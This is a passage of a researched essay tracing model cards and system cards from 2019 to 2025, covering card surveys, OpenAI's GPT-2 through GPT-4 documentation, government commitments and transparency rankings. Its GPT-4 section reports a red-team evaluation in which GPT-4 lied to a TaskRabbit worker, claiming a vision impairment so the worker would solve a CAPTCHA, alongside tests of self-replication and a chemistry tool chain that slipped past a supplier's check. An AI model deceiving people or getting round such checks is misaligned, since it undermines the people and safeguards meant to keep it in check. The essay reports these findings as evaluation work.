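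For Hugging Face's *User Studies*, the guidebook team questioned eight people, including two engineers, a lawyer, an executive assistant and an intern. On average, they read a card's section on bias, risks and limitations second, and it was the hardest to write. Most found an interactive format overwhelming. Nazneen Rajani, who designed that format, had worked with Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues on *Interactive Model Cards* (2022), which dealt with documentation for analysts without formal training in machine learning.

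Because the section on bias and limitations is hard to write, Hugging Face collected wording for it from the more popular models of each type, and its tool offers authors that wording as a starting point. The company also used its templates to generate cards for the 200 most downloaded models. It reported that the ready-made text led people to create more cards. But a warning that suits every model of a type does not show which groups a particular model fails, and an uploader can accept it without having tested anything.

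### What 132 documents contained

Bhat and colleagues did their survey in 2022, three years after the model card paper. They collected 132 documents from four sources:

- 50 cards for popular models on Hugging Face, all with more than 5,000 downloads a month
- 24 cards from GitHub projects whose authors had chosen to write a model card
- 28 cards from companies
- 30 descriptions of models on GitHub that did not mention model cards, for comparison

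The researchers turned the 2019 template into 22 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the document explains when to use the model. They had first tried to judge how well each topic was covered, but the raters disagreed. The yes-or-no questions cover only whether a document contains some information on a topic, so a vague or false statement earns the same mark as a thorough one. Even then, the raters needed three rounds of practice. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.59 in the second round. After the researchers clarified the three most disputed questions, agreement on those reached 0.73. One researcher then rated all the documents.

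Eighteen of the 22 kinds of information appeared in fewer than half the documents. Most documents gave the model's type, its date or version, its intended uses and the kind of input it takes. Only 32% named a use to avoid, and only 35% discussed bias or ethics. Fewer than 10% described how the developers had dealt with an ethical problem, and fewer than 10% supported the discussion with measurements.

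Even these low figures overstate the quality of some of the documents. One language model's card earned a mark for describing its expected input because it stated that the model was for Dutch, though it didn't specify news, reviews or conversation. One company dismissed the question of bias in its card by saying that the model used no demographic data. A third of the documents linked to an academic paper without summarising its main points. By contrast, Nvidia's card for a model that detects people in images warns that it may miss anyone who takes up less than 10 by 10 pixels or is more than 20% hidden. Salesforce's card for CTRL, a language model, records that outside organisations, including the Partnership on AI, evaluated the model before release.

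Company cards had the highest score on 11 of the 22 questions, and the voluntary cards on GitHub had the highest on eight. Hugging Face's cards contained about as much as the GitHub documents that did not mention model cards, and only one of the 50 discussed bias or ethics. Bhat and colleagues concluded that Hugging Face's promotion of the idea, including the label on every page, had not worked. That conclusion is fair for the label, but it does not follow that adopting the template made the other cards better, since developers who choose to write a model card would probably have documented their work carefully anyway.

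The researchers then tested whether software could prompt people to write more. Their tool, DocML, works inside the notebooks where data scientists write and run code. It shows the sections of a model card beside the code, explains what belongs in each, links to good examples and warns the author about empty sections before export. It also connects sections to the code they describe, so an author who changes the code can find the text to update.

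Sixteen people took part, eight with DocML and eight without. Each received a notebook and a poor model card that contradicted the notebook in three places. They had about 20 minutes to choose between two models and complete the card, and another 20 to build a new model and update the documentation. Three people with DocML wrote about ethics, for example noting that the model used race as an input, and nobody without it did. If only these three would have written about ethics with or without DocML, there was still a one in ten chance that all three would be in the DocML group.

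DocML did not help people find the planted errors. The group that had it corrected nine of a possible 24, and the other group corrected ten. DocML did make related code easier to find, and most of its users kept the notebook and the card consistent as they made changes. The experiment could not show whether DocML's prompts would work in an ordinary job, because the researchers had just reminded both groups what a model card was.

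### Liang and colleagues: 32,111 cards

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), a much larger study by researchers at Stanford, Hugging Face and Cornell, counted every model on Hugging Face on 1 October 2022. This was just before ChatGPT appeared, when the number of models on the site was doubling every 22 weeks. The researchers released the study in February 2024 and published it in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that July.

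Of the 74,970 Hugging Face models in the study, 32,111 had a card (42.8%, although the study's text gives 44.2%). Models with cards accounted for 90.5% of all downloads, so someone downloading a model in 2022 would usually have found a card with it. This does not show that the cards attracted the downloads. Well-funded developers are more likely both to build popular models and to document them, and Hugging Face's staff wrote cards for some popular models.

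The researchers used software to sort each card's contents into sections by looking for keywords in the headings and the text.

| Section | All 32,111 cards | 100 most downloaded models with cards |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39.0% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47.0% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67.0% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9.0% |

Because more than half the models on Hugging Face had no card, only about 7% of all models had one with a section on limitations. Even among the 100 most downloaded models, most cards lacked this section, although cards in this group averaged 521 words, compared with 191 for all cards.

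Software can fill in sections of a model card that people neglect. Of the 639 cards that covered environmental impact, 542 had text from AutoNLP or AutoTrain, two programs that build a model and write part of its card, including an estimate of the carbon dioxide emitted. Liang and colleagues welcomed this because it makes developers more aware of emissions. It worked because a program can estimate emissions while it trains the model. Detecting that a model works badly for older men is harder to automate, because somebody must first collect labelled photographs of them.

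Newer cards were more likely than older ones to describe training and less likely to mention limitations. Controlling for model type, the share of cards with a limitations section fell by more than a quarter of a percentage point a week. Because the site was growing so quickly, this probably reflects the habits of new authors more than changes in what earlier authors wrote.

The evaluation sections often left out what Mitchell and colleagues cared about most, which was separate results for different groups. They tended to report one score for the whole test set. Software that classified sentences automatically found results in only 26.9% of these sections, compared with 88.8% among the top 100. The true shares are probably higher, because the software removed tables before analyzing the text and developers often put their results in tables.

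### The experiment on 42 models

Liang and colleagues also tested whether a card makes people more likely to use a model. They chose 42 fairly popular models that had no card or had one of at most 100 words. One team member, a Hugging Face employee, wrote a detailed card for each model. Each card took 40 minutes on average and came to about 600 words. The team uploaded 26 of the cards in the week of 7 November 2022 and 16 the following week. They compared downloads in the three weeks before and after, and did the same for 92 similar models that received no new card.

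The comparison models were necessary because downloads change for many reasons. The researchers used a method called difference-in-difference. Suppose that downloads of the models with new cards rise by 20%, while downloads of the comparison models rise by 5%. The method assumes that without new cards both groups would have risen by 5%, and so credits the cards with the remaining 15 percentage points. In the study's equation,

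Y = β₀ + β₁T + β₂P + β₃(T × P),

Y is a model's weekly downloads divided by its average before the experiment, so that very popular models do not dominate the result. T is 1 for models that received a card and 0 for the others, and P is 1 after the upload and 0 before it. T and P are both 1 only for models that have already received their card, so β₃ estimates the extra change in Y due to the card.

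In the batch of 16 models, average weekly downloads rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while the comparison group showed no significant change. People often cite the 29.0% figure as the effect of a model card. In the larger batch of 26, downloads rose by 2.2% for models with new cards and by 2.4% for models without them, so the cards had no visible effect. Across all 42 models, the average rise was about 12%.

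Liang and colleagues suggested that the Thanksgiving holiday might have hidden an effect in the larger batch, since fewer people were working. But Thanksgiving fell on 24 November that year, within three weeks of both uploads, and the holiday could have affected the comparison models too. Chance is at least as good an explanation, because with 16 models, a few that happened to become popular that month could account for much of the rise. The researchers called for larger randomised studies.

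Downloads are also a poor measure of whether model cards serve the purpose set out in the 2019 paper. If a hospital reads a card and decides not to use an unsuitable model, the card has worked as intended, but the model gets one fewer download. The experiment could show whether documentation attracts users, which would give developers a self-interested reason to write it, but not whether it helps those users choose suitable models.

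### More cards, and thinner ones

Cards became more common after 2022. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) examined 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found that 67.04% had a card. The median card was about 238 words long. The shortest had 11 characters, and the longest had about 2.8 million words.

Developers adapted many of these models from an existing one, the parent, by training it further for a narrower task, which is called fine-tuning. Laufer and colleagues found that the parent's card was, on average, about twice as long as the adapted model's. About 30% of the adapted models had cards containing the words "automatically generated" or "generated automatically". The phrase appeared only in certain kinds of adaptation, so it probably comes from the software that people use to make them. This may explain a good part of the growth since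 2022, because developers who use such software get a card without writing one.

A short card for an adapted model may be adequate if it links to a parent model's card that explains the original training data. But fine-tuning can change which people the model works badly for, and only the person who fine-tuned it is in a position to test that.

The share of models with cards then levelled off. Bajcsy and Keyrouz (2026), in *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation*, counted 2,305,649 models on 22 December 2025, of which 753,881, or about a third, had no card. They also measured how many words each card in three small samples shared with a draft documentation standard. In two samples that ranged from obscure to popular models, models whose cards shared more words with the standard had somewhat more downloads (correlations of 0.31 and 0.33). The third sample,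 of the most popular models, showed no relationship. The word counts look unreliable, because they show the words "number", "available" and "base" appearing in none of the 1.5 million cards, even though one of the site's best-known models is called BERT base.

Studies of what the cards contain agree less closely, partly because they use different samples and definitions. Pepe and colleagues, as summarised in *When Models Meet Users* (2026), found that of 159,000 models, 14% disclosed their training datasets, 18% gave information on bias and 32% specified a licence. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) covers 500 models, about 81% of which had none of the information that belongs under "model details". It also found that good documentation did not reliably indicate good performance. In *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), by contrast, more than 90% of 100 cards described the model's architecture, evaluation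 metrics and computing needs. That sample is small and probably better documented than most, yet several of the topics that matter most for safety appeared in fewer than half the cards.

*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026), the most recent large measurement, scored 97,940 models on their AI bills of materials, which are machine-readable lists of what went into a model. Software generated the lists from each model's files on Hugging Face. The lists were 54% complete on average, and the part that should come from the model card was the least complete, at 19.5%. Some of that gap may exist because the software missed information that a person would find in ordinary prose.

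## 2019 to 2023: from the GPT-2 model card to the GPT-4 system card

Many people who uploaded models to Hugging Face wrote very short model cards, but the companies building large general-purpose models made theirs longer and changed what they covered. OpenAI's cards from 2019 to 2023 show both changes.

OpenAI published its first model card in August 2019 for GPT-2, a language model that continues text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. The company released the model in four sizes over nine months, partly to see whether people misused the smaller ones. The largest had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. OpenAI's *GPT-2 model card* (2019) names the paper by Mitchell and colleagues as its inspiration. OpenAI updated the card in November for the last release.

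### What a text generator did to the template

The GPT-2 card kept the sections on use. Marissa, a member of Hugging Face's team, later quoted them at length in *Add model card*, a new card for the largest version. OpenAI named AI researchers and practitioners as the main users, and thought others would probably use the model for writing help, fiction, games and chatbots. It did not support any use that requires the text to be true, because GPT-2 does not distinguish fact from fiction. It also advised against building GPT-2 into systems that interact with people unless the builders first studied the biases relevant to their use. This warning applied to chatbots, one of the uses OpenAI expected.

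Error rates by group were harder to keep in model cards for text generators such as GPT-2. Developers can count a smile detector's mistakes separately for older men and younger women because every photograph has a right answer, but there is no correct way to continue "The woman worked as a". Hugging Face's card for GPT-2 includes a few lines of code that give the model this prompt and the same prompt about a man, so that readers can compare the results.

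OpenAI tested GPT-2 in-house for biases of gender, race and religion, and found no statistically significant difference between the two largest versions. The comparison did not show how biased either version was, or against whom. OpenAI conceded in its release announcement that the tests were not comprehensive and called for common standards for studying bias. In effect, it left whoever built a product on GPT-2 to do the testing that Mitchell and colleagues had asked model developers to do.

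OpenAI was fairly open about the training data. It collected 40 gigabytes of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and others had voted up, and left out Wikipedia. It did not release the text, but it listed the 1,000 most common sites. Hardware details were harder to find, and Hugging Face took them from a Reddit comment by one of the model's creators.

OpenAI published its main findings on misuse in the announcement. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies. OpenAI's software for detecting GPT-2's writing was right about 95% of the time, which the company thought too low to rely on alone. By 2023, findings of this kind took up much of the GPT-4 system card.

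### GPT-3 and the move behind an interface

GPT-3, released in 2020, was more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2. OpenAI put a model card in the model's public folder, along with statistics on every language in the training data and a list of passages that appeared in both the training data and the tests. In *Dario Amodei Press Statement*, Amodei called the company's study of bias in GPT-3 a first step and named fairness and misuse as important concerns.

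OpenAI kept GPT-3 on its own servers and gave customers access through an API, which let their programs send text and receive a reply. Until November 2021, developers had to join a waiting list. SiliconANGLE (2021) reported that when OpenAI dropped the list, it cited new safety features, including a free content filter, and said it could review developers' applications before launch and monitor them for misuse. Anyone could download GPT-2 and run it without safeguards, but the public's experience of GPT-3 depended partly on filters and reviews outside the model, which a card about the model alone would have left out.

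OpenAI had let some companies use GPT-3 commercially while scholars were still testing it for bias. Sandhini Agarwal, a policy researcher at the company, acknowledged this in a news report reproduced in the AI Incident Database and said "maybe that should change for future models." Agarwal and Gretchen Krueger, who had both helped write the GPT-3 paper, later led the work on the GPT-4 system card.

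### Three meanings of "system card"

Between February and April 2022, three groups began using the term "system card" for three different documents.

Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (23 February 2022) introduced a prototype system card that explained how Instagram orders new posts from the accounts a user follows. Instagram's staff already used model cards as a series of checks to make them consider unintended consequences before a launch. Meta wanted the new card to cover the whole system and to make sense to people without technical training.

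Meta acknowledged several difficulties. Its systems change constantly, and it is always testing new features, so a card may not describe what a particular user sees. Simplifying technical text is risky because one added or missing word can make an explanation wrong, and translation increases that risk. Too much detail could also help people attack the system.

By June 2023 Meta had moved beyond the prototype to 22 cards, which described how Facebook and Instagram rank content, some of the predictions involved and the settings that users can change. Nick Clegg, the company's president of global affairs, announced them in *How AI Influences What You See on Facebook and Instagram*. He acknowledged that people do not find information just because a company puts it on a website, so Meta also let users select a post and read why they were seeing it. Mitchell and colleagues had left open how people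 affected by a model would come across its card, and this feature partly solved that problem.

In March 2022, Gursoy and Kakadiaris of the University of Houston proposed a system card that would record the results of an audit. *System Cards for AI-Based Automated Decision Systems* covers software that helps officials make decisions, such as whether a defendant should stay in jail before trial. Gursoy and Kakadiaris drew up 56 criteria from a literature review and revised them with a panel of experts in law, policy and technology. The criteria form a grid whose rows are data, model, code and system, and whose columns are development, assessment, mitigation and assurance. Several criteria come directly from datasheets, and another requires documentation similar to a model card.

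In this scheme each criterion gets a grade, and the card shows the grades as coloured arcs in four rings, from red for the worst to green for the best. Under one strict rule, a system whose decisions no human can overrule fails the human oversight criterion, however minor its use. Gursoy and Kakadiaris left the grading standards to future work, so an auditor could not yet have filled in a card consistently.

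OpenAI's version appeared that April with DALL·E 2, a system that makes pictures from written descriptions. OpenAI titled the document "DALL·E 2 Preview – Risks and Limitations" and saved it under the file name "system-card". One risk the company described was that merely demonstrating the technology "could motivate various actors to increase their investment", even if the preview itself did no harm.

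OpenAI first gave a limited number of trusted users access to DALL·E 2. *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (May 2022) reported that these users had made more than 3 million images and that OpenAI had since improved its text filters. Later that year OpenAI introduced a technique for prompts such as "firefighter" that mention a person without giving a race or gender. In OpenAI's tests, users were 12 times as likely with it to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds. OpenAI applied the technique "at the system level", so a description of the model alone would have misled customers about the images they would get.

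Fakier suggests in *System Cards Go Hard* that the DALL·E 2 document may have been the first system card, though Meta had used the term earlier. OpenAI's GPT-4 card cites the DALL·E 2 document, Meta's work and the 2019 model card paper. It does not cite the audit scheme, the only one of the three earlier versions of the system card in which someone other than the developer might have done the grading.

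### The GPT-4 system card

GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and OpenAI spent the following months testing and adjusting it before releasing it on 14 March 2023. The system card is the last part of the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023).

The card covers 12 kinds of risk: false statements presented as fact; harmful content; harms of representation, allocation and quality of service; disinformation; weapons; privacy; cybersecurity; risky behaviour that emerges in more capable models; interactions with other systems; economic effects; acceleration of the race to build AI; and overreliance by users. Differences between groups of people, the main subject of the 2019 template, come mostly under harms of representation, allocation and quality of service.

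OpenAI's evidence on bias in GPT-4 consists mainly of examples. Some versions of the model hedged when asked whether women should be allowed to vote. The company concentrated on stereotypes and did less work on what might happen if an employer or lender used GPT-4 to choose between people. OpenAI said such uses need careful testing across groups, much as it had told GPT-2's users to study bias themselves.

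OpenAI recruited more than 50 outside experts for red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system behave harmfully. Their fields included chemistry, nuclear risk, disinformation, law, education and healthcare. OpenAI acknowledged that most had ties to English-speaking Western countries, and that its recruitment method probably favoured risks that academics and AI companies already had in mind.

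Experts tested whether GPT-4 could help someone make a weapon by putting the same questions to the model and to ordinary search engines. GPT-4 saved time, in some cases several hours, without losing accuracy. But its answers were often too vague to use, and longer ones contained more mistakes. The experts could not get it to design a new biochemical substance. This was an early dangerous-capability evaluation, a test of whether a model could seriously help someone cause severe harm. The system card does not give the number of questions or the average time saved, so another laboratory could not repeat the comparison.

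One tester connected GPT-4 to tools for searching the chemical literature, looking up molecules, planning a synthesis and checking what suppliers sell. Starting from a leukaemia drug, the system found similar compounds that were on sale. The tester ordered one, and it arrived at the tester's home even though the supplier had asked for a university or laboratory address. Testing GPT-4 alone would not have revealed this, because the result depended on the tools and the supplier as well as the model.

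The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself to new computers and acquire resources without human help. ARC put the model in a simple program that let it run code, reason step by step and pass work to copies of itself. It asked whether this program, if run on a rented cloud server with a little money and paid access to a language model, could earn more money and set up more copies of itself. The tasks included tricking a particular person into giving up information, installing a language model on a new server, and hiring people through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs.

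In one exchange GPT-4 asked a TaskRabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

ARC found the model ineffective at replicating itself. However, it tested earlier versions than the one OpenAI released, and it could not fine-tune them for the task. The released version could handle longer texts and was in some cases better at solving problems, both of which might matter for replication. OpenAI disclosed these limits in the system card and wrote that ARC would have to test the final version, with its own fine-tuning, before anyone could judge the risk reliably. OpenAI released GPT-4 without waiting for that test.

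Much of the GPT-4 system card compares GPT-4-early, which had few safeguards, with GPT-4-launch, the version that customers received. When asked how to kill the most people with one dollar, the early version offered suggestions and the launch version refused. But the launch version still produced a statement of dislike for Jews when asked to rephrase an antisemitic statement so that Twitter would not remove it. OpenAI said it had picked such examples to illustrate particular problems, so they do not show how often either version fails.

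The overall figures mostly compare GPT-4 with GPT-3.5. GPT-4 responded to requests for forbidden content 82% less often. On a public set of prompts that tend to draw out abusive language, it produced toxic text 0.73% of the time, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5. A customer could reasonably conclude that GPT-4 was safer for general use, but the averages do not show whether it was equally safe for everyone. Buolamwini and Gebru had found the same weakness in overall accuracy figures for face analysis.

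To make GPT-4 safer, OpenAI removed some erotic text from its training data. It then used reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank a model's answers and the model is trained to give the kind they prefer. OpenAI also had GPT-4 grade answers against written rules, sorting each into a category such as a proper refusal, an evasive one, a harmful answer or a safe one. Training then rewarded refusals of dangerous requests and penalised refusals of harmless ones.

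Other safeguards applied to the service rather than the model. OpenAI's usage policies banned uses such as law enforcement, asylum decisions, and legal or health advice. Software and human reviewers looked for violations, and the company could warn, suspend or ban a customer. OpenAI had built and tested the safeguards mostly in English. OpenAI also published an example of a "jailbreak", a prompt that gets around the safeguards.

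The GPT-4 system card, published on the day of the model's release, has a section on acceleration that has no counterpart in the 2019 template. OpenAI feared that releasing GPT-4 would push rivals to hurry and cut corners on safety. It asked forecasters with good track records how different ways of releasing the model would affect this risk. The card reports their prediction that several changes, including delaying the release by another six months, would reduce it.

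### What OpenAI withheld

OpenAI described GPT-4 as a transformer, the usual design for language models, trained on public and licensed data and then adjusted with human feedback. It gave no further details about the model's design or size, hardware, training computation, dataset construction, or training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". One graph plots GPT-4's performance against the computation used to train it, but OpenAI set GPT-4's own figure to 1, so the graph shows the trend without revealing how much computation was used.

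OpenAI did disclose that parts of a public test had accidentally got into the training data, so it left out that test's results. It also promised to give more technical details to outside parties who could advise it on weighing competition and safety against the scientific value of openness.

Researchers objected at once. Ben Schmidt of the software company Nomic AI, quoted on downes.ca, complained that a 98-page paper disclosed "*nothing* about the contents of their training set". Fortune (2023) reported that the founder of a German start-up suggested asking OpenAI whether it would consider changing its name. According to an article reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, *OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research*, critics thought the secrecy betrayed OpenAI's founding principles and made its work harder to replicate. Some added that it would make it harder for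 others to develop safeguards against the dangers of such models.

*Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) noted that the GPT-4 report left out almost all the details needed to understand the model's design, so the paper had to use the published graph for clues about the model's size and data.

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that the company's reasons for keeping GPT-4's details secret were "self evident". He said of its earlier openness, "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong." He argued that AI would become so powerful that releasing it openly would be unwise. But The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, pointed out that he gave competition as the main reason for the secrecy, saying that GPT-4 was hard to build and that many companies wanted to do the same.

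Safety is a stronger reason to withhold some details than others. Full details of the training method might help a reckless developer catch up. A table of the languages in the training data, which OpenAI had published for GPT-3, would help very few people do harm, and it would help a Welsh-speaking customer judge how far to trust the model. Competition explains better than safety why OpenAI withheld the whole list. Mitchell and colleagues had allowed an exemption for proprietary data, but even then they asked for basic details.

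### DALL·E 3, Claude and Gemini

The GPT-4 card did not cover the model's ability to interpret images. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) records that OpenAI released that feature in September 2023 with a separate system card on its risks. A model could now have several cards, written as the company added features.

OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (October 2023) describes the training data in two sentences but explains the filters in detail. OpenAI had found that its filter for sexual images removed a disproportionate number of pictures of women, leaving the model with fewer to learn from, so it relaxed the broad filter and added narrower ones. The 2019 proposals were meant to bring out this kind of connection between data and behaviour.

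The DALL·E 3 card also shows how a developer can study demographic groups when the output has no right answer. OpenAI counted who appeared in pictures made by early users and found that the people were mostly white, young and female. It then had ChatGPT rewrite vague prompts to describe a wider range of people. The card scores six ways of doing this by how well the rewritten prompts met OpenAI's aims. The best scored 77.1, and doing nothing scored 60.8. OpenAI launched with a version that scored 64.0 because of trade-offs with speed and convenience for users. The scores mean little on their own, but they show that the company had a more effective method and chose not to use it at launch.

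Anthropic and Google still used the name "model card" in 2023. Google included a model card in an appendix to its technical report on PaLM 2 in May, and did the same for Gemini in December. In July, Anthropic published *Model Card and Evaluations for Claude Models* with Claude 2, which listed suitable and unsuitable uses and gave results from tests of bias, truthfulness and harmful answers. Anthropic adopted the name "system card" later, and was using it by the time of Claude Opus 4 in 2025. Fakier writes that Anthropic followed OpenAI in publishing system cards, which is right about the practice but not about the name Anthropic used in 2023.

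Amodei and several others who had worked on GPT-3 left OpenAI to found Anthropic. They already knew the format, so the company may not have needed to copy a rival. The documents alone cannot show whether habit or competition mattered more.

### What had changed by 2023

| Part of the 2019 template | GPT-2, 2019 | GPT-4, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Design and size | General design, no size |
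| Intended users | Researchers and practitioners | No separate section |
| Uses to avoid | Advice to whoever deploys the model | Usage policies that OpenAI enforces |
| Results by group | Bias tests, compared between model sizes | Test scores by language, examples of biased answers |
| Training data | Source, amount and 1,000 most common sites | "Publicly available" and licensed data |
| Possible harms | Warnings about bias and false statements | 12 kinds of risk, with outside testing and safeguards |

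Between the GPT-2 model card and the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI added outside red teaming, tests of dangerous capabilities, comparisons of the model before and after safeguards, and a description of how it polices customers' use. It kept the warnings about misuse and bias and continued to state what it had not tested. It dropped the list of intended users and most of the description of the data, and it never reported error rates by group in the form that Mitchell and colleagues had proposed.

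Much of this reinvention follows from what a general-purpose model can do. A smile detector does harm mainly when it makes mistakes, so its card needs to show where those mistakes occur. GPT-4 can also do harm by answering correctly, for instance when someone asks how to make a poison, and a table of errors would not reveal that. Its developers also could not list every use in advance, so a list of banned uses was more practical than a list of intended ones. Because OpenAI ran the model on its own servers, it could enforce the bans and had its own safeguards to describe.

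GPT-4's generality is a weaker excuse for leaving out results by group. OpenAI translated a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects into 26 languages and published GPT-4's score in each, so readers could see how much its performance varied. It could also have compared groups on particular tasks, for example by giving GPT-4 identical job applications under different names. Generality also doesn't explain why OpenAI did not describe GPT-4's training data, since GPT-2 was a general text generator too, and OpenAI had told its users where its training text came from.

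## 2023 to 2026: voluntary promises, public scoring and missing cards

OpenAI published the GPT-4 system card in March 2023 without having promised to publish one. Over the next year, OpenAI and most of its rivals promised governments that they would report on their models, and researchers began ranking companies by how much they disclosed. By the spring of 2025, journalists were reporting it as news when a leading model had no card.

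### Promises at the White House and in Seoul

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. The sixth concerned reporting. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), which gives the full text, the companies undertake to publish reports on all significant new models in scope, covering capabilities, limitations and "domains of appropriate and inappropriate use". Each report should include:

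- the safety evaluations, including tests of dangerous capabilities where it is responsible to publish them
- limitations that affect what the model is suitable for
- a discussion of societal risks such as effects on fairness and bias
- the results of adversarial testing of whether the model was fit to release

The 2019 model card covered suitable uses, unsuitable uses and fairness. But the companies did not promise to describe their training data or report separate error rates for different groups. They also set no deadline, so a company could publish a report months after a release and argue that it had kept its promise.

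It was also unclear which models the promise covered, because it applied only to those "more powerful than the current industry frontier", a frontier that included GPT-4 and Claude 2. If "current" meant July 2023, the promise covered nearly every major model released since, but if it meant the day of a model's release, a company that stayed slightly behind the leader did not have to publish any reports.

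Eight more companies signed in September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Their version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), repeated the promise to disclose safety procedures in public reports. Apple joined in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the September version covered any model more powerful than the signatory's own best. This threshold is easier to apply than the earlier one, and stricter for companies behind the frontier.

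Fortune's *Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI agree to follow AI safety rules* (2023) noted that the voluntary commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account.

The British and South Korean governments announced the second set of promises, the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), on 21 May 2024 with 16 signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, G42, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu. The original signatories included companies from France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China, as well as xAI, which had not signed at the White House. More organisations had joined by February 2025.

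The full text, archived by AGORA (2024), a collection of AI policy documents, again commits the companies to reporting capabilities, limitations and suitable and unsuitable uses. The reporting clause no longer mentions fairness or bias. The main new promise was to publish a safety framework stating which risks are intolerable and what the company will do as a model approaches them. Companies also promised to disclose how they carry out the framework, unless disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". Each company would decide for itself whether these exceptions applied. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a non-profit that tests AI models, lists twelve published frameworks, including those of Amazon, xAI and Nvidia.

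Wang and colleagues later checked how well the 16 White House signatories had kept their promises, using what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. The average company satisfied 53% of them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which also helps to sell them, and all but Apple named unsuitable uses. Even OpenAI missed two of the reporting questions, on limitations and on appropriate uses. The commitments are vague, so scoring them required judgement, and the two scorers initially agreed on only 76% of the answers. Companies may also have done things that they never published, which the scores would miss.

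### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

In October 2023 researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton launched a ranking of companies that make foundation models, the general-purpose models on which others build products. They wrote in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) that they wanted to encourage developers to share more. Rishi Bommasani, a project leader, said in Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* that he hoped comparison with competitors would motivate companies to do so.

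The Index consists of 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, each worth one point. "Upstream" indicators cover what went into the model, such as data, labour and computing power. "Model" indicators cover the model's design, abilities, risks and release, and "downstream" indicators cover its use and the company's policies. For example, a developer earns one point for disclosing how much data it trained on and another for publishing the results of its risk tests when it releases the model. The points are for disclosure, so the developer earns the second point even if the test results are poor.

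In the newest edition, two researchers separately scored each company on every indicator. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that these pairs agreed 89.4% of the time and settled the remaining 138 cases by discussion. The researchers then sent each company its provisional scores, even if it had not taken part. Companies had a week to send a first response, and many then emailed and met with the team. On average, companies corrected or expanded their answers on 18.9 indicators and gained 9.7 points, which raised the average score from about 31 to 41. Some of the gain must have come from correcting the researchers' oversights, but some of it rewarded companies for putting effort into the Index.

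| | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Source of information | Public documents | Reports filed by the companies | Reports from 7 companies, public documents for 6 |
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Highest score | 54 (Meta) | 85 | 95 (IBM) |
| Share of upstream points earned | About 25% | 46% | 27% |

The rise in 2024 does not show that companies' cards had improved. The indicators stayed the same, but the researchers now asked companies to file reports instead of searching for public information themselves. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) found that the average developer disclosed new information on 16.6 indicators while taking part. Without those disclosures, the average score would have been roughly 41, compared with 37 the year before. The Index published the new information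 in its reports, but a customer who read only a model's own card would not have found it.

The fall in 2025 is also hard to interpret. The researchers kept only nine of the 100 indicators unchanged, wrote 55 new ones and made several others stricter. For example, a developer that could once earn a point with a general description of what its model could do now had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model for. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies contacted agreed to file reports, down from 74% in 2024. Companies that filed their own reports scored about twice as high as those whose reports the researchers wrote.

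Some companies did become more secretive, regardless of changes in the scoring method. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power in 2024 but did not name a supplier in 2025. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gave the size of its training data in 2024 (1.2 trillion tokens) but not in 2025. OpenAI explained in the GPT-4 system card how it detected and punished misuse, but the researchers found much less on this in the card for o3, a 2025 model. Of the nine companies scored in both years, seven lost points. Meta fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18, while IBM rose from 64 to 95.

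Companies disclosed little about their training data throughout this period. In 2023 every company was opaque about it, and in 2024 Bommasani and colleagues still listed copyright and access to the data among the areas where most developers disclosed little. In 2025 the companies earned 31% of the points for explaining how they acquired their data and 15% of the points for basic facts such as its size and languages. Eight of the 13 companies earned no points for those basic facts. IBM was the only company to name the sources of the data it had licensed. It earned every upstream point, which shows that a company can disclose this information and stay in business, although IBM's Granite models are smaller and less prominent than GPT or Gemini.

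### Late and missing cards

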